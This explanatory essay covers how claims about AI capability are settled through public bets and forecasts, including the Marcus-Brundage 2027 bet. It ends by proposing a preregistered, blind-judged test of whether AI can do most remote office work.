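In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $10,000 each, with the winnings going to charity. Under their published rules, three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

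No computer has won the bet for Kurzweil yet. GPT-5's success in 15-minute games doesn't count, because the rules he and Kapor set in 2002 require two-hour interviews. Those rules settled the length of the test for their bet, though critics still argue about how long a fair Turing test should last. The two also committed themselves to a test that now looks like a better measure of humanlikeness than of intelligence, so Kurzweil could win the money without changing many people's minds about whether machines can think.

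In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who later scored the AI Impacts milestones, made a smaller bet of $100 with a reader. He bet that by June 2025 AI would be able to draw scenes whose details had to fit together correctly, such as a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. They wrote five prompts, and Alexander would win if, for at least three of them, at least one of ten pictures was right in every detail.

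Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers also disputed whether the pictures were right in every detail, and a data-labeling company ruled against him. He withdrew his claim, then claimed victory again in July 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The bet fixed the prompts, the number of pictures and the date, but Alexander could still misjudge the result in his own favour. He was confident that AI could draw both people and robots, so replacing people with robots probably seemed a trivial change to him. A judge who saw the original prompts and the pictures without knowing who stood to win would have been less likely to accept the change.

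*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a broader bet between Marcus and Brundage. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In a September 2026 post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The panel still has a year to decide, so the standings below are estimates based on results for similar work.

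| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Undecided, pending a trial with new films |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Undecided, pending a trial with new novels |
| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | Undecided, since models still make some false statements |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly shown: GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are simple puzzles |
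| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided, though Astra's weak citations in First Proof are a bad sign |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Doubtful: OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October |
| Write a Pulitzer-standard book with little or no human help | Undecided, and dependent on the judges' taste |
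| Write an Oscar-standard screenplay with little or no human help | Undecided, and dependent on the judges' taste |
| Make a Nobel-standard scientific discovery with little or no human help | Arguable: in November, a month after the weaker zeta function result, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, but the task also says "paradigm-shifting" |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably achieved, by Anthropic's and Axiom's Lean proofs |

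Marcus's view that AI has done none of the ten tasks is now hard to defend for the last one. He could object that "arbitrary proofs" means AI must be able to convert any proof, but Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups have some of the longest and most difficult proofs in mathematics.

Ordinary professionals can do only seven of the tasks, so to win, Brundage needs AI to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair objection to treating the bet as a test of AGI. An AI system that did only the other seven tasks, even perfectly, would lose Brundage the bet, though it would be more versatile than almost any person. But Brundage accepted the list, so he can't complain that Marcus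 changed the criteria afterwards.

The stakes show more about Brundage's opinion than about Marcus's. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than a 10/11 chance, or about 91%. It would make sense for Marcus even if he were very optimistic and gave AI a 90% chance, although his writing makes clear that he isn't.

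### A question that lost its answer

A question can also become unanswerable because whoever applies the criterion changes it. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, one question about OpenAI's own risk rating for persuasion had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster had given a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise that rating from medium to high.

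The missing answer affects the forecasters' measured accuracy. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the rating at medium, the forecasters' Brier score on the risk questions would have improved from 0.26 to 0.23, which is better than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had raised the rating, the score would have worsened to 0.28.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed the category because of the survey, and a company should be free to improve its safety rules. The survey organisers' mistake was to let the question depend on OpenAI continuing to rate persuasion. They could have copied the framework's definitions into the question and named someone else to apply them if OpenAI stopped. Naming another judge isn't enough by itself, since a future panel like LEAP's can also change its standards.

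The question also mixed up what AI would be able to do with whether OpenAI would admit it. An outside judge applying the same definitions would have made OpenAI's willingness to admit it irrelevant.

### A registration for office work

The claim that AI can do most remote office work would matter to nearly everyone with a desk job, and it is specific enough to test. A registration might look like this.

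| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2027, an AI system on public sale can produce usable work on tasks that take up more than half of the hours people spend on remote office work in the United States |
| Task sample | 500 tasks, ten from each of 50 occupations. Organisers choose occupations at random, in proportion to hours worked. They then pick random hours from employees' records and take whatever task each hour belonged to |
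| Human baseline | For each task, a professional with at least three years' experience, but new to the case, gets the same files and instructions. The professional and the AI system can put questions to the same colleague |
| Harness | The developer's own publicly available harness decides the result. Organisers also report scores with a standard harness, for comparing companies |
| Budget | One attempt per task, without human help, costing no more than the professional's pay for it |
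| Threshold | The whole 95% confidence interval for the share of usable work must be above 50%. The test is void if judges find less than 80% of the professionals' work usable |
| Judges | Three practitioners per task, with no financial ties to AI companies, who don't know whether a person or AI did the work. The majority decides whether an employer could use it without substantial correction |
| Deadline | Systems must be on sale by 1 September 2027. Organisers publish the results by 31 December |
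| Failures | Organisers publish every score, including those of systems whose developers try to withdraw, and the judges' reasons |
| Changes | None after registration. If the organisers drop out, a named substitute applies the same rules |

Sampling working hours instead of tasks keeps short tasks from dominating the sample. An eight-hour report is 16 times as likely to be picked as a half-hour email, so the share of sampled tasks a system passes is an estimate of the share of working hours it could cover.

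A score of 51% would not be enough to pass, because it could be luck. With 500 independent tasks, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. But tasks from the same occupation resemble each other. If results within an occupation have a correlation of 0.1, ten tasks provide as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 5.3, independent ones. The 500 tasks are then equivalent to about 263 independent tasks, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, and a system needs about 56% to pass.

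The test would be cheap compared with the decisions that depend on it. If the 500 tasks take an average of six hours each and everyone earns $50 an hour, the human baseline would cost $150,000. A professional and an AI would each complete every task, and paying three judges to spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 pieces of work would cost another $75,000. Each additional AI system would add $37,500 for judging its 500 pieces of work, plus the cost of running it.

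### Objections to the registration

A system that passed could still be unable to hold a job. Each task comes with files and instructions, but office workers also have to notice what needs doing, remember last year's dispute with a client and learn from their mistakes. The forgetful office system described earlier might pass easily. Organisers could test for this by giving AI systems whole jobs for three months, but they could afford to test far fewer jobs, and the results would come later.

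The pass mark also allows 44% of the work to be unusable, which is more than an employer would accept from an employee. If checking a piece of work takes 20% as long as doing it, and a person has to redo the 44% that fails, the employer still needs 64% as many hours of human work as before. Passing the test would therefore be better evidence that AI saves time than that it can replace people. A few of the failures might also be disastrous, such as a payment to the wrong account, but they count the same under the registration as a badly formatted report.

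A stricter version of the claim would require a system to do at least 90% of the tasks in more than half of the occupations. Ten tasks per occupation would be too few, since a system that succeeds 80% of the time would get at least nine out of ten right 38% of the time. Organisers could register both versions under different names, with more tasks for the stricter one. They would have to stop a company that passed only the easier version from claiming to have passed the stricter one.

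A representative sample would be hard to get because many employers would refuse to hand over real contracts, medical claims or personnel files, and their refusals would remove the work in which mistakes matter most. Similarly, programmers held back tasks from METR's trial, so the trial probably understated AI's benefit. Here, the missing work might make AI look better or worse. Publishing the refusal rate for each occupation would show how much work was missing, but not how AI would have done on it.

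Judges might also recognise AI's writing style and mark it down, or give it higher marks because it is fluent. Asking them after marking to guess who did each piece of work would show whether they could tell, but it wouldn't change the marks they had already given.

An optimist and a sceptic would be tempted to write rules that favour their own side, such as a lower or higher pass mark. They could write the registration together, as Marcus and Brundage did with their bet, and each state beforehand what they would conclude from a pass or a failure. Organisers could test the systems that companies sell without their permission, by buying access like any other customer, but would need permission to test a system that a company uses only internally.
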